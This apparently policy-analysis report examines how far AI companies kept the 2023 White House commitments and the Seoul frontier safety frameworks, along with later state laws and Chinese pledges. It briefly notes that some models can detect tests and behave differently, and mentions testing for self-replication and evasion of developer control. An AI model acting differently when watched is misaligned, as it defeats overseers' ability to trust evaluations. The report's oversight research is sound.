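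Several well-known developers never signed, including xAI, France's Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. The White House may never have asked some of them, in which case they were not holdouts.

President Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete" in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues, was the first comprehensive attempt to check whether companies had kept them. The table lists the eight commitments and the average score for each.

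| Promise | Yes-or-no indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
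| Publish each model's abilities, limits and suitable uses | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 | 55% |
| Apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach people about it | 3 | 35% |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model without the developer's safeguards.

The model-specific commitments applied only above a capability threshold. The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), limited them to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. Few of the September signatories were trying to beat GPT-4, so most could have signed that text without taking on much. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

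### How a company wins a point

Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the original wording. They scored all 16 companies only on what the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They searched for documents by hand and with an AI search tool. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. A zero means they did not find enough public evidence, so the company may still have kept the promise in private.

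One indicator covered red-teaming by outsiders. The companies had promised a "detailed red-teaming regime" that drew on independent experts. To earn the point, a company had to describe an organised exercise devoted to outside testing and explain what the testers did; bug bounties did not count.

OpenAI earned the point for its Red Teaming Network, a group of outside experts who help it assess risks. Adobe did not, because it described only work with outside security researchers and a bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws. IBM had hired another company to attack its Granite model but also scored zero because it did not explain how the testing worked. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned the point by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in 2023. IBM may have had its model tested more thoroughly than some of these companies, but it published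 less about the testing.

Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled any disagreements. The two researchers initially agreed on 363 combinations (76 percent), which the paper calls substantial agreement. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, given that about half of the final answers were yes. A different team could reasonably have scored some companies several points higher or lower.

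### What the scores were

The 16 companies scored 52 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13 percent). All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps to sell the models. None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models before and after release.

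The high score for labelling AI-generated sound and images is misleading. Eight companies received full marks because their main models produce neither. In the paper's detailed tables, Palantir also received full marks for protecting model weights, because the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer. Counting only the indicators that applied to each company lowers the overall average to about 49 percent.

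The paper reports a headline average of 17 percent for protecting model weights, with 11 companies scoring zero. Those figures count Palantir as a zero, but the paper's detailed tables would give an average of 23 percent and ten zeros. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each scored two of the three points, and Amazon and Google each scored one.

These figures probably understate the companies' actual security, because a company has good reason not to tell thieves how it guards its models. The promise also covers only proprietary and unreleased weights, but the researchers scored Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI on models whose weights those companies had already released. Still, secrecy does not fully excuse the zeros. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so companies can evidently disclose something about their security. Anthropic, for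 example, published a policy that mentions a programme for detecting insider threats.

### Early signatories and Forum members

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and those that signed that September averaged 42.5 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged 74.4 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 39.0 percent, an even wider gap. In the paper's detailed tables, the averages for the September signers and the non-Forum companies are about two points higher. Without the automatic points, the gap between Forum members and the rest widens to about 40 points.

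Part of the Forum's lead comes from the scoring. Its members automatically received one point for sharing information with other companies and another for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. Together these are worth almost 7 percentage points. A few non-members earned one of the two points in other ways. IBM, for example, did so through the AI Alliance, an industry group.

The two comparisons also largely overlap, because all six Forum members signed in July 2023. Inflection, the only other company in that first group, scored 37 percent, below the September group's average. This suggests the signing date mattered less than whatever distinguishes Forum members, such as their size or their work on frontier models. But Inflection is only one company, and an unusual one, since Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024.

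Late joiners in the Climate Challenge programme also did less than early ones, but researchers there could measure emissions. Large frontier developers may score well on the White House commitments partly because they employ more people to write safety reports.

### Why so many scores were low

Wang and colleagues blame vague wording for many of the difficulties. For example, the companies promised to protect children without specifying how much protection would be enough. The researchers credited useful steps even when a company also worked against the promise. They gave Meta the point for its work with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

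Companies sometimes interpreted the promises more generously than the researchers did. Meta said that publishing details of its models' abilities and limits fulfilled its promise to share information, but the researchers counted only information beyond what was public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty but received no point because it did not state that the bounty covered its AI systems.

*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a review Transformer published a year after the first signing, gave only Anthropic and OpenAI the point for covering every danger that the commitments list for testing. One of those dangers is a model's ability to copy itself. A Meta spokesperson told Transformer that the company did not test for this specifically but did test whether models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which might be a step towards it.

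The scoring was stricter than the commitment in at least one case. Companies committed to set up rewards for reporting flaws *or* to include AI systems in an existing bug bounty. The researchers gave a separate point for each, so a company that did exactly one kept its commitment but scored only 50 percent. This happened to Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta. If either action had been enough for full marks, the average for this commitment would have been 50 percent instead of 34 percent.

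Some promises also suited some companies poorly. Palantir mainly sells software that uses other developers' models, so a promise to guard frontier model weights requires little of it. Scale AI tests other developers' models for danger, but the researchers scored it on Donovan, its own product for military and intelligence planning, and found no description of internal red-teaming. They recommend tailoring commitments to each company's role. The White House did this in separate 2024 commitments on sexual abuse images, which gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations.

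Late joining explains less of the difference in scores. Apple had only about five months between signing and the cut-off for evidence, which may account for some of its zeros. For instance, it had said it intended to label AI-generated images, but the researchers found no evidence that it had begun. The September signatories had more than 15 months, about two fewer than the first group, and that difference can hardly account for a gap of 26 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the promises fitted the first group's existing business practices better.

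### Good paperwork and good conduct

Scoring companies on what they publish rewards those that write the most about their precautions. Apart from promising to report on their models, the companies had not promised to publish anything about how they kept their commitments, so the method suits that promise best. The researchers defend relying on published evidence because the companies made their promises in public and have spoken in favour of transparency.

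A company can also score well despite poor conduct. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming, based mainly on its report about its o1 model. Transformer cites a Washington Post article in which an OpenAI whistleblower said the company squeezed internal tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into a single week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The two accounts do not contradict each other, because they concern different models. But the study excluded press reports, so even a well-documented failure of this kind could not have lowered a score.

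The two reviews also disagree about OpenAI's bug bounty. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that the programme excluded problems with OpenAI's models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both bounty points, including one for extending the programme to model issues, and cited a document from 2023. Stein-Perlman also said that the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out important problems, such as ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. All three companies still received the point for including AI in their bounties, because the indicator is yes-or-no and doesn't measure a programme's quality.

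More disclosure would solve some of these problems. Wang and colleagues propose that companies publish a report six months after signing on what they did about each promise. Anthropic already had a web page matching its actions to its commitments. But someone would still need to check such reports. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that outsiders do not know the results of companies' red-teaming or exactly what it tests for.

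Even an honest and complete report might not be enough, because some recent models can detect a test and behave differently during it. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that transparency stops working as a remedy when models can do this. He compares six arrangements for governing AI and rates voluntary commitments by frontier developers as the weakest in design. The ratings are one person's judgements, but the problem with testing doesn't depend on them.

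### A comparison that could show an effect

These scores don't show whether signing changed anything, because the researchers assessed only signatories, and only once. Some points went to work that began before the 2023 commitments, so signing cannot have caused it. Meta received two points for a climate research partnership and a free AI course that it had described in 2022, and Salesforce received one for its role in a child-protection task force that dated from 2019.

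A better study would use the same 30 indicators to score both signatories and similar companies that never signed, based on their documents from before July 2023, many of which survive in web archives, and from the end of 2024. It would then compare how much each group had improved, as King and Lenox did for chemical firms.

A comparison group of companies that did not sign would be hard to find. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek all started in 2023, so they have almost no record from before the commitments. Older non-signatories, such as Alibaba or Israel's AI21 Labs, face different laws and customers. The commitments may also have raised standards across the industry, as the 33/50 programme may have done for toxic chemicals, in which case comparing signatories with non-signatories would understate the effect of signing.

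Researchers could avoid part of this problem by comparing practices within the same company. The commitments covered red-teaming and the security of weights, for example, but did not ask companies to disclose the energy they used in training or where their training data came from. If signatories became more open about the subjects the commitments covered than about the others, and non-signatories did not, that would be decent evidence that the commitments affected disclosure. Checking the companies' conduct would still require access to their internal records, as INPO's inspectors have at nuclear plants.

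### After the change of administration

In September 2023 the Biden administration described the commitments as a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The following month Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

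The commitments gave the new administration little to undo, because they carried no penalties and, as Wang and colleagues note, nobody had created a way to monitor whether companies kept them. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Every signatory had earned its point for joining a safety forum by joining the institute's consortium.

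The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has not passed such a law. California and the European Union have adopted rules on some of the same subjects, but the commitments do not specify which government's regulations would replace them. A signatory could therefore argue either that its promises still stand or that they have lapsed.

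Public evidence of what companies do may have become scarcer since then. Controlplane Labs' *They Asked for Regulation*, a critical blog post, reports that the average score in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 41 out of 100 in a year. The share of companies that submitted their own reports fell from 74 to 30 percent. The 2025 index revised its questions and added companies, so some of the fall may be due to a harder test and a different mix of companies. Meta's score fell by 29 points. Mistral never signed the commitments, and its score fell by 37, so the decline was not confined to signatories.

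## The Seoul commitments: safety frameworks promised, published and missing

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would decide in advance what to do if testing showed that a model was too dangerous to release. The 2023 White House commitments had not covered this. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.

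Each company that signed the Seoul commitments promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, to explain how it would keep its models below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. Each company would publish a safety framework covering all this by the next summit, in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

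The companies also reaffirmed a list of good practices that closely matches the eight White House commitments. The new promises were more demanding, but each company would choose its own thresholds. The text covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that falls behind has fewer obligations. Companies could change their approach later if they told the public and gave their reasons.

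### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

Three of the sixteen had a framework before they signed. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own four days before the Seoul announcement. Naver published one in June 2024, as did Magic, a start-up not among the original sixteen, in July.

Most of the others waited for the deadline. Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and Nvidia all published between February 3 and 17, 2025, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). By the end of the Paris summit, ten companies had final frameworks and xAI had a draft. Nvidia published its framework six days after the deadline.

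Seven documents in fifteen days are hard to explain except by the deadline. This is better evidence that the programme influenced companies than the White House scores could provide, though the effect is on publishing and may not extend to how the companies build their models.

Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax signed after Seoul, bringing the number of signatories to twenty. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in the March 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found the same twelve that December, and Zhu still counted twelve in September 2026. Of the signatories that missed the deadline, only Nvidia and xAI later published a framework.

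*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts eight signatories that broke the promise to publish. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of them, the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu along with Inflection, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute. The other two are IBM, which summarised its existing rules for managing AI without addressing severe risks, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

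These eight are members that have not complied, while DeepSeek and Alibaba are holdouts, having neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. Outsiders know as little about how Mistral would handle a dangerous model as they do about DeepSeek, but Mistral can say that it signed.

The twelve companies out of twenty that published frameworks include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which train many of the most capable models, so the count understates the coverage. But counting documents also makes the companies look more compliant than they were. A week after the Paris summit, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, judged that most of the original sixteen companies had fallen short of what they promised, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

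### xAI's draft and final framework

xAI published its framework on the first day of the Paris summit but labelled it a draft. It put out a slightly different draft ten days later and the final version on August 20, 2025, more than six months after the deadline.

In July, between the draft and final versions of its safety framework, xAI released its new flagship model, Grok 4. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model was released without a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits, although xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The paper adds that the draft contained specific capability thresholds and that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds.

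xAI could reply that a draft binds nobody, and there is no evidence that it dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4. Still, the Seoul text asked companies to set thresholds so that outsiders could tell when a model had crossed one. In this case outsiders could tell, and it made no difference to the release.

xAI weakened other promises too. In the February draft, it committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but in the August version it said only that it might show vetted outside teams unredacted copies of its publications. It also promised in the draft to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances, then changed this to "may notify".

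Zhu compared the revision with the earlier version promise by promise and found 34 substantive changes. Seventeen weakened, removed or relocated a promise, ten strengthened one and seven added something new. xAI's December 2025 version had set a lenient numerical limit on lying, fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test of honesty. In June 2026 xAI replaced that limit with a general statement about acceptable risk.

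xAI never published an explanation for any of its four revisions. It was the only one of the seven companies with more than one version to explain none of them, even though all seven had promised in Seoul to give reasons for such changes.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

METR's December 2025 comparison shows how many of the twelve frameworks contain the main things the companies promised in Seoul.

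| Element | Frameworks that have it | Frameworks that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

Only the frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three. So by the end of 2025, six of the twenty signatories had published the core of what they promised.

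Even that figure comes from a lenient count, because METR recorded whether a framework mentions an element, not how firmly the company commits to it. METR credited xAI with capability thresholds based on a passage about thresholds that xAI "may utilize".

Stelling and colleagues, who work mainly at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed how firm the promises are by scoring the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. "We will" scored higher than "we may consider". A vague mention earned 10 or 25 percent on a criterion, and a detailed commitment earned 75 percent or more.

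Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18. The researchers deliberately set a high standard, so the low totals do not mean that the companies take almost no precautions. A more useful benchmark is a framework that copied the best existing provision on every criterion, which would score 54 percent, three times the median.

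The promise to stop is among the vaguest. Most frameworks say the company "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and they usually leave the decision to the chief executive or other senior managers. Under OpenAI's framework, leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". None of the twelve scored even 25 percent for defining how much risk is too much in terms an outsider could check. Seven scored zero on internal audit, so those companies have no documented counterpart, even internally, to the inspectors that INPO sends to nuclear plants.

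Some of the strongest provisions come from companies that are not at the frontier. G42, an Emirati company, scored 90 percent for promising annual outside audits, compared with OpenAI's 50 percent. It ranked third overall, though SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. These scores, like the White House scores, cover only what companies wrote.

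### Promises that changed after publication

A company can also weaken its framework by revising it. Zhu traced individual promises through twelve revisions, most of them published in 2025 and 2026, by seven companies. Of the substantive changes to existing promises, 75 percent weakened, removed or relocated the promise.

That figure excludes 173 new promises. If they count as improvements, slightly less than half of all the changes made the frameworks weaker. But a new promise to publish a report does not make up for a lost promise to halt a dangerous model, so neither percentage is a good measure of whether the frameworks became safer overall.

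Readers who relied on the companies' announcements would have missed much of this. Zhu found that, for the eight revisions that came with an ordinary explanation, the companies did not mention 30 percent of the changes. For another 34 percent, they named the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. For example, Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities. In one of them, it had removed the figure of a doubling in the speed of AI progress and left only "substantially accelerating".

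Zhu made these judgements with the help of Anthropic's Claude models, and no second person coded the changes independently. The models' answers often differed on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, so the 34 percent figure is less certain than the rest.

In March 2025, less than two months after publishing its framework, Meta replaced the file without giving it a new version number. The new file no longer covered models that match the frontier, only those that exceed it.

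In April 2026 Meta published a second version of its safety framework. For models in its "high" risk category, the instruction "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". The change is smaller than it sounds, because Meta must still have strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level before deploying such a model.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, saying that rivals had not made the same promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that by July, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had contained all three elements.

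### Whether signing predicts a better rating

The Future of Life Institute also asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies, whether or not they have signed any commitments. The table combines the grades in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) with the ranking of nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Grade, July 2025 | Rank, July 2026 |
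|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | 1st |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C | 2nd |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C− | 3rd |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D | 4th |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | Not graded | Between Meta and xAI |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | 7th |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 8th |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Not graded | 9th |

The four highest-ranked companies all signed, but the lowest-ranked company did too. In 2026 Alibaba Cloud, which had not signed, ranked above the signatories xAI and Mistral. DeepSeek, another non-signatory, also ranked above Mistral. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. The signatory Zhipu had also failed in 2025, scoring 0.62 out of 4.3, slightly above DeepSeek's 0.37.

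Alibaba Cloud also improved its position without signing. The Independent reported that in December 2025 it ranked at the bottom of a list of eight, just behind DeepSeek. Seven months later it ranked ahead of DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral.

Publishing a framework predicts the rankings better than signing does, but this is partly circular because safety frameworks are one of the six subjects the experts grade. Both holdouts are also Chinese, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of not signing from differences in law, language and local custom about what companies publish.

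The signatories also show a selection effect. The three companies that had frameworks before Seoul average 29 percent in Stelling and colleagues' scores, while the nine that published afterwards average 16 percent. The first three are also the top three in the institute's ranking. As with the early joiners of Climate Challenge, their better results are weak evidence of what signing achieved.

The rankings also don't show whether the best companies are safe enough. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 panel gave no company more than a D+ on existential safety and failed six of the nine. This category covers preparation for AI that could escape human control or cause a catastrophe of similar size.

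### When publication became a legal duty

California and New York have since made the promise to publish a legal requirement. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for both statutes. California's legislators noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of compliance rules and cases, quotes the passage.

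| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Main duty | Publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it | The same |
| Urgent incident reports | Within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

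SB 53 applies its main duties to "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The RAISE Act has nearly identical text, according to Zhang and colleagues, though it is stricter in places.

Under SB 53, a developer must describe how it tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or evading its developer's control, and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. It must publish the new version of its framework and a justification within thirty days of any material change. xAI broke its promise in 2025 by repeatedly revising its framework without explanation, and doing the same in 2026 could violate the law.

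Neither law depends on whether a company has signed a voluntary commitment. xAI was not a signatory of the White House commitments and Meta refused the European code, but both almost certainly meet California's tests. It is less clear whether companies that never published a framework do. Alibaba, IBM and Samsung easily exceed the revenue limit, so whether they are covered depends on how much computing power they have used to train a single model. A smaller company such as DeepSeek or Mistral may fall below the revenue limit however capable its models are. California might also struggle to collect a fine from a company with few assets in the United States.

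Nine months after SB 53 took effect, Zhu still counted twelve publishers, so the law had not yet produced a framework from any company that had failed to write one voluntarily. So far, it has mainly made existing publishers answerable for what they wrote.

The law largely lets developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, then fines them for breaking their own rules, so companies have a reason to write less and keep their frameworks vague. Stelling and colleagues add that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Even a clear violation would be affordable, since a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover.

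Some companies have also separated their legal obligations from their voluntary commitments. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law, alongside its older voluntary policy. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may carry no legal penalty.

Zhu's comparison of revisions from before and after January 2026 shows little sign of improvement so far. The share of altered promises that became weaker fell only from 78 to 72 percent, while the share of changes that companies did not clearly identify rose from 60 to 67 percent. There are too few revisions to attribute either shift to the law. Zhu argues that the law requires the wrong document, because a justification can explain why a framework changed without listing what changed. He proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or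 weakens the framework. Anthropic comes close by publishing a marked-up copy of most revisions, but it did not publish one for the revision that dropped the promise to pause.

The federal government has tried to stop state laws of this kind. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also asked for a proposal for Congress to override them. Zhang and colleagues point out that an executive order generally cannot displace a state law without an act of Congress. If Congress did override both laws without replacing them, American developers would again be free under domestic law to withdraw their frameworks or change them without giving a reason.

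## Chinese developers: domestic pledges and absence from Western ones

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the commitments in Seoul. In January 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that more Chinese signatures at the Paris summit could help build a global consensus among AI companies. MiniMax signed days before that summit (MLex, 2025), and 01.AI also signed. The commitments were therefore open to Chinese companies, so Moonshot, which makes some of China's strongest models, is a holdout like DeepSeek and Alibaba.

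None of the three Chinese signatories is among the twelve companies that METR lists as having published a safety framework. But in November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) as having published one and begun to implement it. The institute took some of its entries from a survey of the companies, which may explain the difference.

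### The domestic commitments

Most of the Seoul holdouts signed a Chinese pledge. In December 2024 a state-backed trade body published the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) with seventeen signatories. They include DeepSeek, though the English copy in the AGORA archive translates its name as "DeepQuest".

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Among the first 17 to sign in China |
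|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | No | Yes |
| Baidu, ByteDance (through a subsidiary), Huawei, Tencent | No | Yes |
| Moonshot, StepFun | No | No |

The signatories promised to appoint someone to lead on safety, attack their own models before release to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, explain their models' limits and do safety research. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) says that these promises closely mirror the Seoul text. That is fair for testing and risk management, but the Chinese signatories did not make the most demanding Seoul commitment, which is to name an intolerable level of risk and stop if they cannot stay below it. They agreed instead to define "realistic safety risk baselines". They also agreed to prioritise testing large models in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and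 law. *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) uses the pledge as an example of "imagined convergence" between Chinese and Western concerns.

A revised version came out in July 2025 under the name of CnAISDA, a network of Chinese research institutions. The *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) added international cooperation and a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". It also dropped the 2024 text's request that companies look for "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, so it is more explicit about misuse but less explicit about loss of control.

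It is unclear who signed the revision. Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent. A reader commented on their article that companies had not yet signed the document, which was a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original. CnAISDA's text has no list of signatories, which fits the reader's account. However, Zhang and colleagues report that five new companies signed the revised version. Even if DeepSeek did not sign it, its 2024 signature would still stand.

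The organisers have followed up on the pledge to some extent. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the government-affiliated institute that drafted it, counts 22 signatories in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). In July 2025, eighteen companies disclosed 43 practices, between two and three each on average, such as how they organise their safety teams and test their models. CAICT proposes outside testing to verify such disclosures, so for now readers have to rely on the companies' own accounts.

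In 2025 CAICT itself tested fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. But according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, most of its published results are anonymous, so customers cannot avoid the worst performers. Zhang and colleagues write that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities without publishing the results.

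The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety tests of 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. It found results for 31, or 3.6 percent, and only nine models had results published by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Seven of the nine developers were among the first to sign the domestic pledge.

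These figures do not prove that the companies broke the pledge. The count includes models from before the pledge and gives a minor release the same weight as a flagship. The pledge requires companies to test their models and describe each model's limits, but not to publish the test results.

### Binding rules on the same companies

Chinese developers face binding rules whether or not they sign voluntary pledges. Since August 2023, a developer whose public AI service could influence opinion or mobilise people has had to register it and pass a security assessment before release. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, likens the process to licensing and counts 302 systems registered by the end of 2024. American federal law has no equivalent, so DeepSeek faces a stricter check in this respect than OpenAI does at home.

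But the check mostly covers other dangers. Developers must show that a model upholds "core socialist values", does not discriminate and respects individual rights. A detailed national standard covers 31 categories of risk, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. A chatbot could pass the check by refusing to discuss forbidden political topics and still give useful advice on a biological weapon.

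Chinese authorities recognise the larger risks. Their AI Safety Governance Framework discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it is guidance that companies may disregard. The 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI risks without creating new duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. So although China has stronger release controls than the United States, it too relies largely on companies' own judgement about catastrophic risk.

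### Open-weight models and coverage

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. As of late 2026, the best of these models trail the American leaders by some months overall, and by less on some tasks. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 could carry out long tasks by itself as well as models like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

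Within a day of its release in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 replaced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for programming websites and apps, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). A lead in one kind of programming does not show that Moonshot had caught up in general, and public rankings do not include American companies' unreleased models.

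Even so, this gap is small enough that missing signatories matter. The developer that briefly beat Anthropic's best public model at one task had not signed the Seoul commitments and was not among the first signatories in China.

The gap in the commitments' coverage looks larger when measured by use. Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for 1 percent of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69 percent in February 2026, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Sequoia is an investor, and the figure counts adapted models rather than the people who use them and excludes closed services such as ChatGPT. But it suggests that programmers who want a model they can modify now usually start with one from a company that has not joined the Seoul commitments.

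Publishing weights also limits what any later promise can achieve. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can watch for dangerous requests, ban a user, add a safeguard or switch the model off. Once it has published the weights, other organisations can host and modify them, as Scientific American noted of Kimi K3. Moonshot could delete its own copy and stop offering the service, but everyone who had downloaded the model would still have it. CAICT concedes that simple safeguards of this kind are hard to apply to open models. Blocking American access to Chinese models, which DW reported President Trump threatened to do in July, would not recall those copies either.

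The decision made before publication therefore matters most. Under the Chinese pledge, companies should take "appropriate safety measures" when they release models openly, but the pledge doesn't specify these measures. There are some signs of caution. Concordia AI's briefs from autumn 2026 report a staged release of GLM-5.3 and limits on Kimi's use for cyberattacks.

The Chinese government has so far accepted the risk of open-weight releases. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable, and notes that open models spread Chinese technology around the world. Concordia AI judged that new export controls on AI in October were "not the end of open weight". The problem is not limited to China, since American companies such as Meta and Nvidia have also published weights.

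### Distillation as free riding

American officials also accuse Chinese developers of taking a short cut called distillation, in which a developer puts questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. One project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages and used these to train a Qwen model. Reuters found the project in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

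This is an unusual kind of free riding. The outsiders in the ten-firm game benefit from other firms' precautions, whereas a company that distils a rival's model benefits from the rival's research spending. This affects safety indirectly. If followers can catch up cheaply, a developer that slows down to test a model loses its lead sooner, so caution puts it at a greater disadvantage.

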